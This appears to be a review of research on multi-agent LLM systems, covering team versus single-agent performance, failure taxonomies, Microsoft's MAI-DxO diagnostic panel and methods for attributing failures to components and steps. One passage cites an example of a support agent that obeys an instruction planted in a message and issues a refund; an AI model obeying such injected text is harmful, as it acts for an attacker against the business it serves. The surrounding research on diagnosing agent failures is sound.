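The predictable agent is easier to manage because the shop can learn which complaints to send to a person. Retries help the less predictable agent far more, but only if something reliably detects each failure and the failed attempt did no lasting harm.

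Consistency can improve while average success hardly changes, as it did with the critics that Saeidi and colleagues trained for customer-service agents. Those tasks were fairly short conversations. Measuring consistency over long runs is expensive. Repeating a run 100 times would cost about $190,000 at the average cost of the proof-search runs that Xu, Zheng and Han studied.

### One agent compared with four kinds of team

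Dividing work among agents adds handoffs, where errors can enter, and gives other agents a chance to catch them. Kim and colleagues measured the net effect on task success in 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five architectures:

- a single agent
- independent agents, whose answers the system joins together without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their work
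- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between the other agents

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of them on the other two. Every architecture had the same tools, task prompts and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per trial. An equal budget matters because a team of agents may do better simply by using more computing.

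The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the team designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
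| PlanCraft (crafting items in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The 80.8% gain is a relative increase, from 34.9% success to 63.1%. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change from adding agents was −0.3%, though the effect on particular tasks was large.

The traces suggest why. In the financial tasks, separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item, in that order. A centralised team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Teams also averaged 11 to 44 turns, compared with about seven for a single agent, so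 the same total budget left less reasoning for each turn.

On the web research benchmark, seven centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Three pairs of teams differed only in which model directed the other. In each pair, the team whose stronger model carried out the work scored two to five points higher. This is some evidence against the common arrangement of a strong planner with weaker executors, though the differences were small.

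### What "17-fold error amplification" means

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures cannot be multiples of the single-agent failure rate, because the published average for that rate is 53.4% and even doubling it would exceed 100%.

The figures are trace-level estimates of how much extra computation comes from coordination failures, with a single agent set at 1.0. The researchers based them on an analysis of the text in the traces. They also define a task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The published average success rates give (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466) = 1.18 for independent agents, or 18% more failures than a single agent, and 1.01 for centralised teams.

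Teams that used an orchestrator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Orchestrators were particularly good at reducing omissions of earlier information, with a rate of 8.3% compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages, at 12.4%.

The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret, even as an estimate of extra work. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the study records no coordination failures among them, yet they have the highest figure. The researchers also used a single amplification value for each architecture across all six benchmarks. In their statistical model, amplification had no significant effect on success by itself, and they conclude that differences in efficiency and overhead explain the results better. The study supports having something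 check the agents' work before combining it, but the benefit is much closer in size to the task-level figures than to the difference between 17.2 and 4.4.

### Predicting when a team will help

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression formula to predict success from the model's general ability, the task and the architecture. It predicts that extra agents help less as the single agent's success rate rises, with no benefit beyond about 45%. This is probably because a good single agent leaves few errors for a team to correct, while coordination still adds overhead. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the 45% rule matched the results in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

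The threshold is less certain than that match suggests. The term representing the shrinking benefit is statistically significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The researchers point to another term that remains significant after this correction, but it shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks where single agents also do well. There are also clear exceptions to the threshold. Centralised teams did worse than single agents on the command-line tasks, even though single agents scored below 45%, and debating teams did 5.6% better on the office tasks, where single agents scored well above 45%.

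The formula explained a modest share of the variation in success, about 37% (R² = 0.373), on configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. The full formula was better at ranking designs and picked the best architecture for 87% of the configurations left out. But in a test on three newer models doing web research, it picked the hybrid every time, and a centralised or decentralised team always did better.

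A company would therefore do better to test a single agent on its own tasks first, then see whether a team of agents improves on it with the same budget. It also has to test safety separately, because a team can complete more tasks while failing to meet a safety goal.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Success rates don't show what went wrong. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. They worked with six expert annotators to develop the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which groups 14 failure modes into three categories. The shares below come from 1,642 traces.

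| Category | Share of failures | Typical failures | Where to look in a composed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task or role, repeating steps, losing the history, not knowing when to stop | Planner's instructions, executor, memory and orchestrator |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | Handoffs, especially between planner and executor |
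| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking incorrectly | Critic, and the orchestrator's rule for ending a run |

The last column is only a rough guide, because MAST classifies kinds of failure, not the components responsible. In the refund example, the critic clearly checked too little. The planner's missing subtraction could count as a failure to follow the task or as information withheld from the executor. The executor's outdated policy page doesn't fit easily into any category, although it would have caused a wrong payment by itself.

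Although verification failures made up a small share of the total, Cemri and colleagues found that checks were often superficial. One system's checker, for example, confirmed that a chess program compiled but did not test whether it followed the rules of chess. Better checks might also have caught many of the failures in MAST's other two categories. The researchers improved some systems by changing the roles and checks while keeping the same model, so at least some of the failures came from the design.

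Trained annotators applied the categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The share of failures in each category is less stable. An earlier version, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes, gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three categories, based on just over 200 traces. The shares also come from systems built on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may repeat fewer steps, for example, which would raise the shares of all other failures even if those failures became no more common.

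*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* also argues that MAST concentrates on design faults, such as ambiguous prompts, and needs to be supplemented with a separate account of silent failures. A more recent taxonomy, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), allows several labels for one run because failures often have several interacting causes. That suits the refund better than a single label would. But the taxonomy covers only runs that ended with a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same communication problems occur in successful runs, which a developer would need to know before using one of those problems as a warning sign.

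### A diagnostic panel that did well

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO is a case where several roles helped a model that was already strong. The system works through a simulated case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before it commits to a diagnosis. As DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) explains, one underlying model plays five doctors:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases
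- one chooses up to three tests per round that would distinguish between them
- one, the challenger, looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis
- one watches costs and can veto expensive tests that would add little
- one checks the reasoning for contradictions

DoNews describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 focused on nerve problems, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. The panel linked the bleeding gums to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, suspected scurvy and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. The challenger is meant to prevent early fixation like GPT-5's, in which one wrong assumption shapes every later step.

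*Science* published the study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026).

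A comparison with the same model working alone is a better test of what the panel contributed. These comparisons with physicians don't show it, because physicians differ from the system in much more than its division into roles. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, tested OpenAI's o3 with and without the panel.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Estimated medical cost per case |
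|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, more accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel could therefore match o3's accuracy for about 30% of the cost, or make about a third fewer errors than o3 for slightly less money. Across models from several developers, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. Most of the lead over physicians still came from the underlying model, as Yesil (2026) also argues in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*.

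Kim and colleagues' 45% rule would have predicted no benefit from the panel for a model that was right 78.6% of the time. The panel may have helped because its five simulated doctors discuss the same case instead of each handling a part of it, which adds criticism without splitting up the information. The tasks also differ, and the panel uses instructions written with physicians' help for this one job, whereas Kim and colleagues deliberately used general ones. But because one model plays all five roles, the challenger may miss the same errors as the doctor it is challenging.

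The results also provide little evidence about safety in a hospital. Yesil points out that real care is unpredictable and often involves missing data, unlike the simulated cases, and that an accurate diagnosis is not the same as a better outcome for the patient. The physicians were generalists, while hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Microsoft has begun a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

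## What it means for one component to have caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step responsible for a failed run, so that a developer knows what to change. Researchers often call that step the decisive step, but they define it in several ways, and the component held responsible for a failure can depend on the definition used.

The overpaid refund is an example of this. In step 1, the planner omits the earlier refund. In step 2, the executor proposes a refund of 45 euros, and in step 3 the critic approves it. Suppose for now that this critic, unlike the original one, could have opened the order record and the current policy but did not. Suppose also that if the critic had rejected the proposal, the agent would have paid the correct 18 euros.

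### The first error

The simplest choice is the earliest step that is wrong:

m = min{t : step t is an error}

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as an error only if it commits the agent to something rather than just reading information, is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads the task away from a solution. The planner had the order record, so its omission at step 1 is the first error. It is less clear that the executor made an error. If the old policy page carried no date, relying on it may have been reasonable, even though the rate was wrong.

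A first error does not always make a run fail. In the study's runs on software, computer use and science, agents completed the task in 30.5% of the cases where they had made a mistake.

### The earliest correction that would have saved the run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. Their definition asks what would have happened if one action had been right. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the run after someone corrects component i's action at step t. The error is decisive if

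Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

Which component caused the refund failure depends on how the other components behave after one is corrected. If they behave as before, the critic is the only component whose correction alone gives the right payment, so the critic is responsible. But Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the planner also repairs the executor's mistake, and the planner's step becomes the decisive one.

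*ReCast* (2026) instead reruns the system from the corrected step. The result then depends on how the other components behave the second time. If the executor happens to find the current policy page, correcting the planner is enough. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for each step and gives the step a score of 1 if at least one of them leads to success, so one lucky run could give the planner the full score.

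The people who labelled Who&When followed a looser rule. They had to choose the component that had made the most serious mistake, even if none had made an obvious one, and they could use some subjective judgment. In the refund example, they could choose the executor, because its wrong rate adds 15 euros to the payment and the planner's omission adds only 12.

### The point of no return

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, present TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. Their formal definition looks for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Let Ω be 1 for success and 0 for failure, let τ≤t be the run up to step t, and let C(τ≤t) be the set of feasible ways to continue it. Then

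t* = min{t : Ω(τ≤t followed by τ′) = 0 for every τ′ in C(τ≤t)}

The agent can still pay the right amount until the critic approves the 45 euros. After that, the payment tool simply runs the request, so the critic's approval is the decisive step.

Much depends on which continuations count as feasible. Neither the original critic nor the executor had access to the order record. Once the planner had omitted the earlier refund, no later component could have detected the omission, so failure was already inevitable at step 1, barring a lucky guess.

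Nobody can test every way a real run could have continued. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of programming agents, therefore uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that the researchers did not see the agent recover from the error. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) similarly labels the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. In the refund example, that failure is the planner's omission, because nothing in the run corrected it, although the critic could have.

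This rule can also identify a later step than the one labelled in Who&When. In one Who&When run, the orchestrator recovered from the labelled failure by switching from a web-browsing agent to one that reads files. According to Barke and colleagues, the run became unrecoverable only later, after an error involving an invented file path.

### The recoverability rule

TraceElephant's working rule also depends on each component's role. If a later verifier or orchestrator is explicitly responsible for catching a mistake, the run remains recoverable until that component misses it. In Chen and colleagues' example, a component invents a fact at step t and a verifier that should detect it at step t + 2 does not, so the decisive step is t + 2.

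In the refund example, responsibility under the rule depends on what the critic's job was. If the critic had to confirm that the shop owed the proposed amount, the critic is responsible. If it only had to check the arithmetic, it did its job, and the planner is still responsible because no later component had to look for the earlier refund.

By contrast, when several repairs seem able to save a run, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favors the step that introduced an error over later steps that carried it out, passed it on or exposed it.

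| Definition | Responsible for the refund | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First error | Planner | The planner did not have the earlier refund in its input |
| Earliest saving correction | Critic | Correcting the planner also repairs the later steps |
| Most serious mistake | Executor, if measured in euros | Annotators judge seriousness differently |
| Point of no return | Critic | The critic could not see the order record |
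| First failure without recovery | Planner | A later component repaired the omission |
| Recoverability rule | Critic | The critic's job was only to check the arithmetic |

Another method, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), selects the latest step at which another attempt still measurably changes the risk of failure. The model repeats a step many times without correction, and the run continues each time. The method chooses the latest such step because repeating an early step also repeats everything after it, so even an irrelevant step can seem to affect the result.

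Shah's example is a support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, makes the payment and writes a confirmation. The decision to refund is the decisive step, because the payment only carries it out.

### When several components share the cause

Testing the refund's components one at a time hides part of the explanation.

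| Components corrected | Payment |
|---|---|
| None | 45 euros |
| Planner only | 33 euros |
| Executor only | 30 euros |
| Planner and executor | 18 euros |
| Critic, with or without the others | 18 euros |

A test of single corrections would clear both the planner and the executor, yet together their mistakes account for the whole overpayment.

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) studied this problem in simulated robot accidents. When two commands were each enough to cause an accident, removing only one did not prevent it, so a method that tested them separately found neither responsible. They also ran a team of models on school mathematics problems and deliberately introduced faults. In 138 of 145 failures, the cause was shared between a model that solved the problem wrongly and the component that combined the answers. This share is high partly because the study's rules gave the combining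 component a duty that, if met, would have prevented nearly all of the failures.

One response is to label every step that contributed meaningfully to the failure, as annotators did for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026). When no correction is sufficient alone, *DCFA* (2026) instead chooses the single correction that reduces the failure most. If the refund agent had no critic, this would be the correction to the executor, which lowers the payment by 15 euros. A developer who fixed only the executor would still have an agent that overpaid by 12 euros.

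### Dividing the cause into shares

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides an outcome among its contributors. Suppose someone corrects the three components one at a time. For each possible order, the credit goes to the component whose correction first makes the refund right.

| Order of correction | Component that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Planner, executor, critic | Executor |
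| Planner, critic, executor | Critic |
| Executor, planner, critic | Planner |
| Executor, critic, planner | Critic |
| Critic, planner, executor | Critic |
| Critic, executor, planner | Critic |

The critic gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The planner and the executor each get 1/6.

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Let v(S) be 1 if correcting the set of components S gives the right refund, and 0 otherwise. With n components, the share of component i is

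φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. For the planner, the second bracket is 1 only when S contains the executor alone, which gives 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide rewards among agents. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply them to failures. Shah estimates the shares from repeated runs because a model may act differently each time. In a simulated three-step process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step almost nothing. The shares should have added up to 0.91. This confirms that the method works when the answer is known, but a real agent has many more steps and would need far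 more runs.

The shares also depend on how the shop measures the failure. The calculation above treats every wrong payment as equally bad. If the shop instead divides up the 27 euros it overpaid, correcting the planner saves 12 euros whenever it comes before correcting the critic, which happens in half of the possible correction sequences. The planner's share is therefore 6 euros. The executor's is 15/2 = 7.50 euros, and the critic's is the remaining 13.50 euros. The critic's share for the same run falls from two-thirds to half.

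Du and Chen use a different measure of responsibility. Its values need not add up to 1, which avoids the impression that one component's responsibility reduces another's. A component's degree of responsibility is 1/(|X| + |W|), where X is the smallest set of causes that must change together to prevent the outcome, and W is the set of anything the calculation must hold fixed. Changing the critic alone is enough to prevent the failure, so its degree is 1. The planner and the executor must change together, so each has a degree of 1/2.

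### Why a large share is not proof of fault

The critic has a large share because it acts last and can stop both mistakes, so improving it is a good way to prevent overpayments like this one. The share does not show that the critic did anything wrong. If its job was to check the arithmetic, it did so correctly. "Correcting" the original critic means giving it access to the order record and the current policy, which only a developer could do.

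Adding a second critic makes the difference clearer. Suppose it has the same information as the first, could also have stopped the payment on its own, and also approves it. Each critic's share is then 5/12, and the planner and the executor have 1/12 each. The first critic's share has fallen from 2/3 to 5/12, although its behaviour, and therefore any negligence, is unchanged.

A share also describes only one run and doesn't account for the effort each repair takes. Deleting the outdated policy page would not have made this refund correct, but it takes little effort and would prevent the same mistake in later runs. A developer should probably do that as well as improve the critic.

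Du and Chen separate four questions that courts ask about negligence: whether someone had a duty, whether they breached it, whether the breach contributed to the outcome, and what harm resulted. If the planner's duty was to pass on everything relevant to the amount, it breached that duty. If the critic's only duty was to check the arithmetic, it did not breach its duty. The planner could therefore be at fault even though its share is only 1/6, while the critic is not at fault even though its share is 2/3.

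In one set of tests, changing only the standard of duty, with the causal facts held constant, changed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases. An organization that wants to assign fault therefore has to write down each component's duties before a failure occurs.

Du and Chen also found that in 58.7% of the Who&When runs, a component with a supervisory role, such as a verifier or orchestrator, was silent during the decisive error but was not labelled responsible. They identified these components by their role names, so some may have been unable to detect the error. Still, the figure suggests that labels naming a single component often leave out a possible failure of supervision.

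### How far experts agree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) introduced MP-Bench, a benchmark designed to preserve disagreement between experts. Three experts independently examined 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explaining why and describing what the component should have done. The researchers deliberately gave them no preferred view of what a correct run should look like.

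All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Some of this disagreement came from different ideas about how to do the task. In one illustration, an analyst who expected the agent to search the web first saw starting with code as an error, while another analyst accepted it.

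TraceElephant's annotators agreed much more, even before they discussed uncertain cases. Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They say they divided the runs among three annotators in that round, but they don't state how many runs more than one person labelled, so it is hard to judge how precise these figures are.

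Other studies with detailed rules also found good agreement. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one. Barke and colleagues report an average of 0.89 on 30 runs, mainly as evidence that their failure categories are clear.

These results are compatible with MP-Bench's. Its experts could mark any number of steps and had no shared rule for choosing them, while the other annotators had to find one step under a common definition. The figures also measure different things, because a raw disagreement rate is not corrected for chance agreement. High agreement shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but it does not show that the definition identifies the cause, since annotators told always to blame the last component would also agree.

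In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with one correct answer understate how well models can attribute failures, because they count other reasonable answers as wrong. When the researchers ran models several times and compared their combined rankings with the experts', the models did far better than chance. This supports the argument, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier poor performance came from the labels, because the models were mostly newer than those in the original Who&When tests and the scoring gave credit for matching steps that only some experts had marked. A better test would score the same models on the same runs against both kinds of label.

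Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a test in *DoVer*. They re-examined 29 Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agent had tried several plans, each of which could have its own decisive error. Five involved poor coordination, and in seven the researchers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. In one run, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.

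GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. This is some evidence for In and colleagues' claim, but the sample is small and uncertain cases may be harder. The researchers also noticed the uncertain labels while comparing them with models' answers, so they may have been more likely to question labels that models disagreed with.

### Causal, engineering and moral responsibility

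Some of the disagreement disappears once people specify what they want to know. Causal responsibility concerns what made a difference to the outcome. The earliest saving correction identifies one action whose correction would have changed the result, and Shapley values measure how much correcting each component matters on average. The point of no return is when the last chance to prevent the failure passed, which helps a designer decide how early a monitor has to act.

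Engineering responsibility concerns what to change to prevent the failure from happening again. The first error shows where a run went off course and can reveal a weakness in planning that later checks usually hide. The recoverability rule identifies a safeguard that failed. Neither necessarily gives the best repair, because a developer must also consider costs and the effect on other runs. Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each repair the same failed run. Their system, DoVer, therefore tests a diagnosis by making a change and letting the run continue, without requiring the diagnosis to match a single correct label.

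Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and none of the definitions of the decisive step determines that. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) instructs annotators to consider whether someone contributed to the outcome, could have acted otherwise, had relevant knowledge or control, and had a relevant role or duty. In the shop, these criteria apply most naturally to people. An employee who knew that the agent used the old policy page and left it online may deserve some blame. So may a developer who knew that the critic had no access to earlier refunds but still let it approve payments. Neither person appears as a component in the trace, and their legal liability is a separate question.

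## How accurately failures can be traced to a component

However a developer defines the decisive step, someone has to find it in a trace that may have hundreds of entries. On failures that people have labelled, the best automated methods now identify the same component as the annotators about two-thirds of the time, and the same step in about half of short runs and a third of long ones. Even a very good method would not match every label, because experts often disagree about the step, but at these rates a developer still has to check each diagnosis.

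### Reading and searching a trace

The simplest method is to give a language model the task and the whole trace and ask which component and step caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues compared this with two other methods on Who&When. In the first, the model reads the trace in order and stops at the first step it considers decisive. In the second, it picks the half of the trace it thinks contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. This takes only six decisions for a 64-step trace, but one wrong decision rules out the correct step.

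No method of reading a trace is best on every benchmark. On TraceElephant's 220 failures, Chen and colleagues found the labelled failure step in 28.1% of cases by reading the whole trace at once, 16.7% by reading it in order and 12.9% by repeatedly halving it. An agent that could move around the trace and retrieve entries as needed reached 30.3%. On other benchmarks, reading in order works better than reading everything at once.

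Several methods help the reader of a trace. CORRECT supplies error patterns from traces that people have already labelled, and RAFFLES has one model propose a step as the source of the failure while others judge the proposal against set criteria. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) instead shortens the trace. Its program works backwards from the final result, linking steps through handoffs and recurring numbers, identifiers or phrases. It replaces repeated text with references, adds an outline of the whole run and sends the shortened trace to a model in a single call.

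In the refund run, the model could trace the figure 45 from the critic's approval back to the executor's proposal, and use the handoff to find the planner's instructions. The missing 12 euros would be harder to find because no later message repeats that figure. The model would have to detect an omission.

Luo and colleagues compared CoLFA with ten other methods, which they reran under the same conditions on Who&When and on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. In the four main comparisons, CoLFA was only 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best of the other methods, but it used 66–90% less text. For a company with thousands of failed runs to examine, the reduction in text probably matters more than the extra accuracy.

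### Building a graph of influences

A graph can show directly which later steps used the results of earlier ones. CHIEF, for example, turns a trace into a hierarchy of causes using a fixed scheme. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, let a model design the graph for each trace:

1. A builder inspects the log and groups steps into nodes, noting what each node received and produced.
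2. It links an earlier node to a later one if the later one inherited something connected with the failure.
3. A critic compares the graph with the log, and another component corrects any mistakes, for up to three rounds.
4. A reader starts at a suspicious node and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if the log confirms that the error came from there.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the same 125 failures in several forms to measure what each change contributed.

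| Form of the trace | Labelled step found |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4% |
| Log grouped by component | 48.8% |
| Graph with fixed nodes | 52.0% |
| Adaptive graph, read all at once | 50.4% |
| Adaptive graph, explored by the reader | 55.2% |

The adaptive graph was worth building only if the reader could explore it. With it, the reader correctly traced only 11 more of the 125 failures than with the raw log. Simple grouping helped an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, much more, raising its accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%. A clear layout seems to make up for a weakness that the newer model mostly doesn't have.

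### Training a specialist

A developer can also train a model specifically for attribution, but this normally requires many labelled failures. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that such labels are costly and often ambiguous. *AgenTracer* creates its own labelled failures by inserting faults into runs and replaying failed runs with changes, then uses them to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

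*ReCast* keeps an existing language model unchanged and trains a much smaller network on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. For each step, the system records the pattern of activations and how far they lie from the average in successful runs. The small network, trained on 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs, then ranks the steps using the whole trace.

Ranking the steps in a failed run gives the developer a shortlist. On one part of TraceElephant, *ReCast* ranked the labelled step first in 35.7% of failures and among the top five in 78.0%. But picking a step at random was right about 13% of the time there, so many of these traces are probably short, and a shortlist of five may cover much of the run.

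### Replaying a run with one step changed

The methods so far produce a judgement about the cause without testing it. Counterfactual replay tests whether changing a step would have saved the run. *CausalFlow* needs a failed run and a verifier, which is a test that can recognise success. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a step and asks a model for three small corrections, showing it the earlier steps and feedback on the failure.
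2. It puts in the first correction, keeps everything before that step and reruns everything after it.
3. If the verifier accepts the new result, the step counts as causally responsible. Otherwise the system tries the next correction.
4. It repeats this for every step except the last, and for each responsible step it prefers the successful correction that changes the least text.

Leaving out the last step makes sense, because replacing a wrong final answer with the right one would "repair" every run. Searching a 50-step run may take 3 × 49 = 147 reruns, containing 3 × (49 + 48 + … + 1) = 3,675 new steps. A shop would also need a test copy of its payment system, or the reruns could send real money.

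*CausalFlow* repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate was 52.4% on school mathematics, 44.5% on medical questions that required browsing, 41.2% on short programs and 21.9% on difficult web questions. Many of the web failures came from missing information, which correcting a single reasoning step could not supply.

These figures measure how often failures were repaired, and repairing a failure does not always reveal its cause. On the programming tasks, Self-Refine repaired 80.3% of failures without looking for a responsible step, though it rewrote more of each program. The model proposing corrections also saw the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the figures by 21 points on the web questions and 6 on the medical ones. Some steps may therefore have passed the test because they were convenient places to insert the answer.

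The programs were the clearest case of real replay because software could run them and check the output. For the two browsing benchmarks, a model only predicted whether the changed run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each by hand and estimated that 90.9% of the repairs to web questions and 86.2% of those to medical questions were valid.

### Results since 2025

Who&When is split into 126 failures from automatically assembled teams, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 from hand-built systems, averaging 51.6 steps. The table gives the main results on Who&When and later benchmarks.

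| Work | Failures | Component named | Step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | TraceElephant, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, with replay | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Who&When, automatic teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| The same | Who&When, hand-built systems | 63.8% | 29.3% |
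| *ReCast*, October 2026 | Who&When, automatic teams | Not reported | 45.4% |
| The same | Who&When, hand-built systems | Not reported | 33.3% |

Component accuracy is higher than step accuracy partly because a run has far fewer components than steps. A method can also name the right component for the wrong reason, by picking a different step that the same component took.

Better models account for much of the progress. In 2025, the best step result on the automatic teams was 25.4%. Claude Opus 5 scored 46.4% on the raw log, and the adaptive graph added 8.8 points. But *ReCast* reports only 27.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, also a new model, when it read each whole trace at once.

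Replay has improved accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues had an agent name the steps likely to have caused a failure, then reran the system from those steps to test them. This raised the number of correctly located steps from 67 to 73 of 220, or from 57 to 60 when the agent did not know the right answer to the original task. Replay can rule out a wrongly named step, but it can't identify the right one if the agent never named it.

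A method can find more steps without naming more components. On the hand-built systems, the adaptive graphs and CHIEF both found 29.3% of the steps, but CHIEF named the component in 72.4% of cases, compared with 63.8% for the graphs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports similar losses on some longer traces and suggests that methods built around one structure may miss failures that don't fit it.

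*SIRCA* (2026) normally returns a set of causes, and needed an extra stage to reduce the set to the single step that Who&When requires.

*BLADE* (October 2026) reports higher average accuracy for its method across five sets of failures, at 66.8% for identifying the component and 57.6% for the step. However, some of those failures were artificial, and simply reading the whole trace found 52.0% of the steps.

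### Injected errors and the clues they leave

*Who&When Pro* (2026) needs no human labels because it creates failures in which the faulty step is already known. It takes a successful run, replays the first part exactly, injects an error at a chosen step and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video.

Scores on these failures are much higher. *ReCast* found 91.4% of the faulty steps in a test set of text runs after training on other runs from the same collection. The best result from prompting a model without training was 63.6%.

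In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) show that a method can score well on failure attribution without any understanding of the failure. They trained a simple classifier on word patterns and had it score each step separately, so it could not compare steps. In 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, it found every injected error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. It found 95.2% in a second, larger group of runs. Together, the two groups make up 3,587 of the collection's 6,257 text runs.

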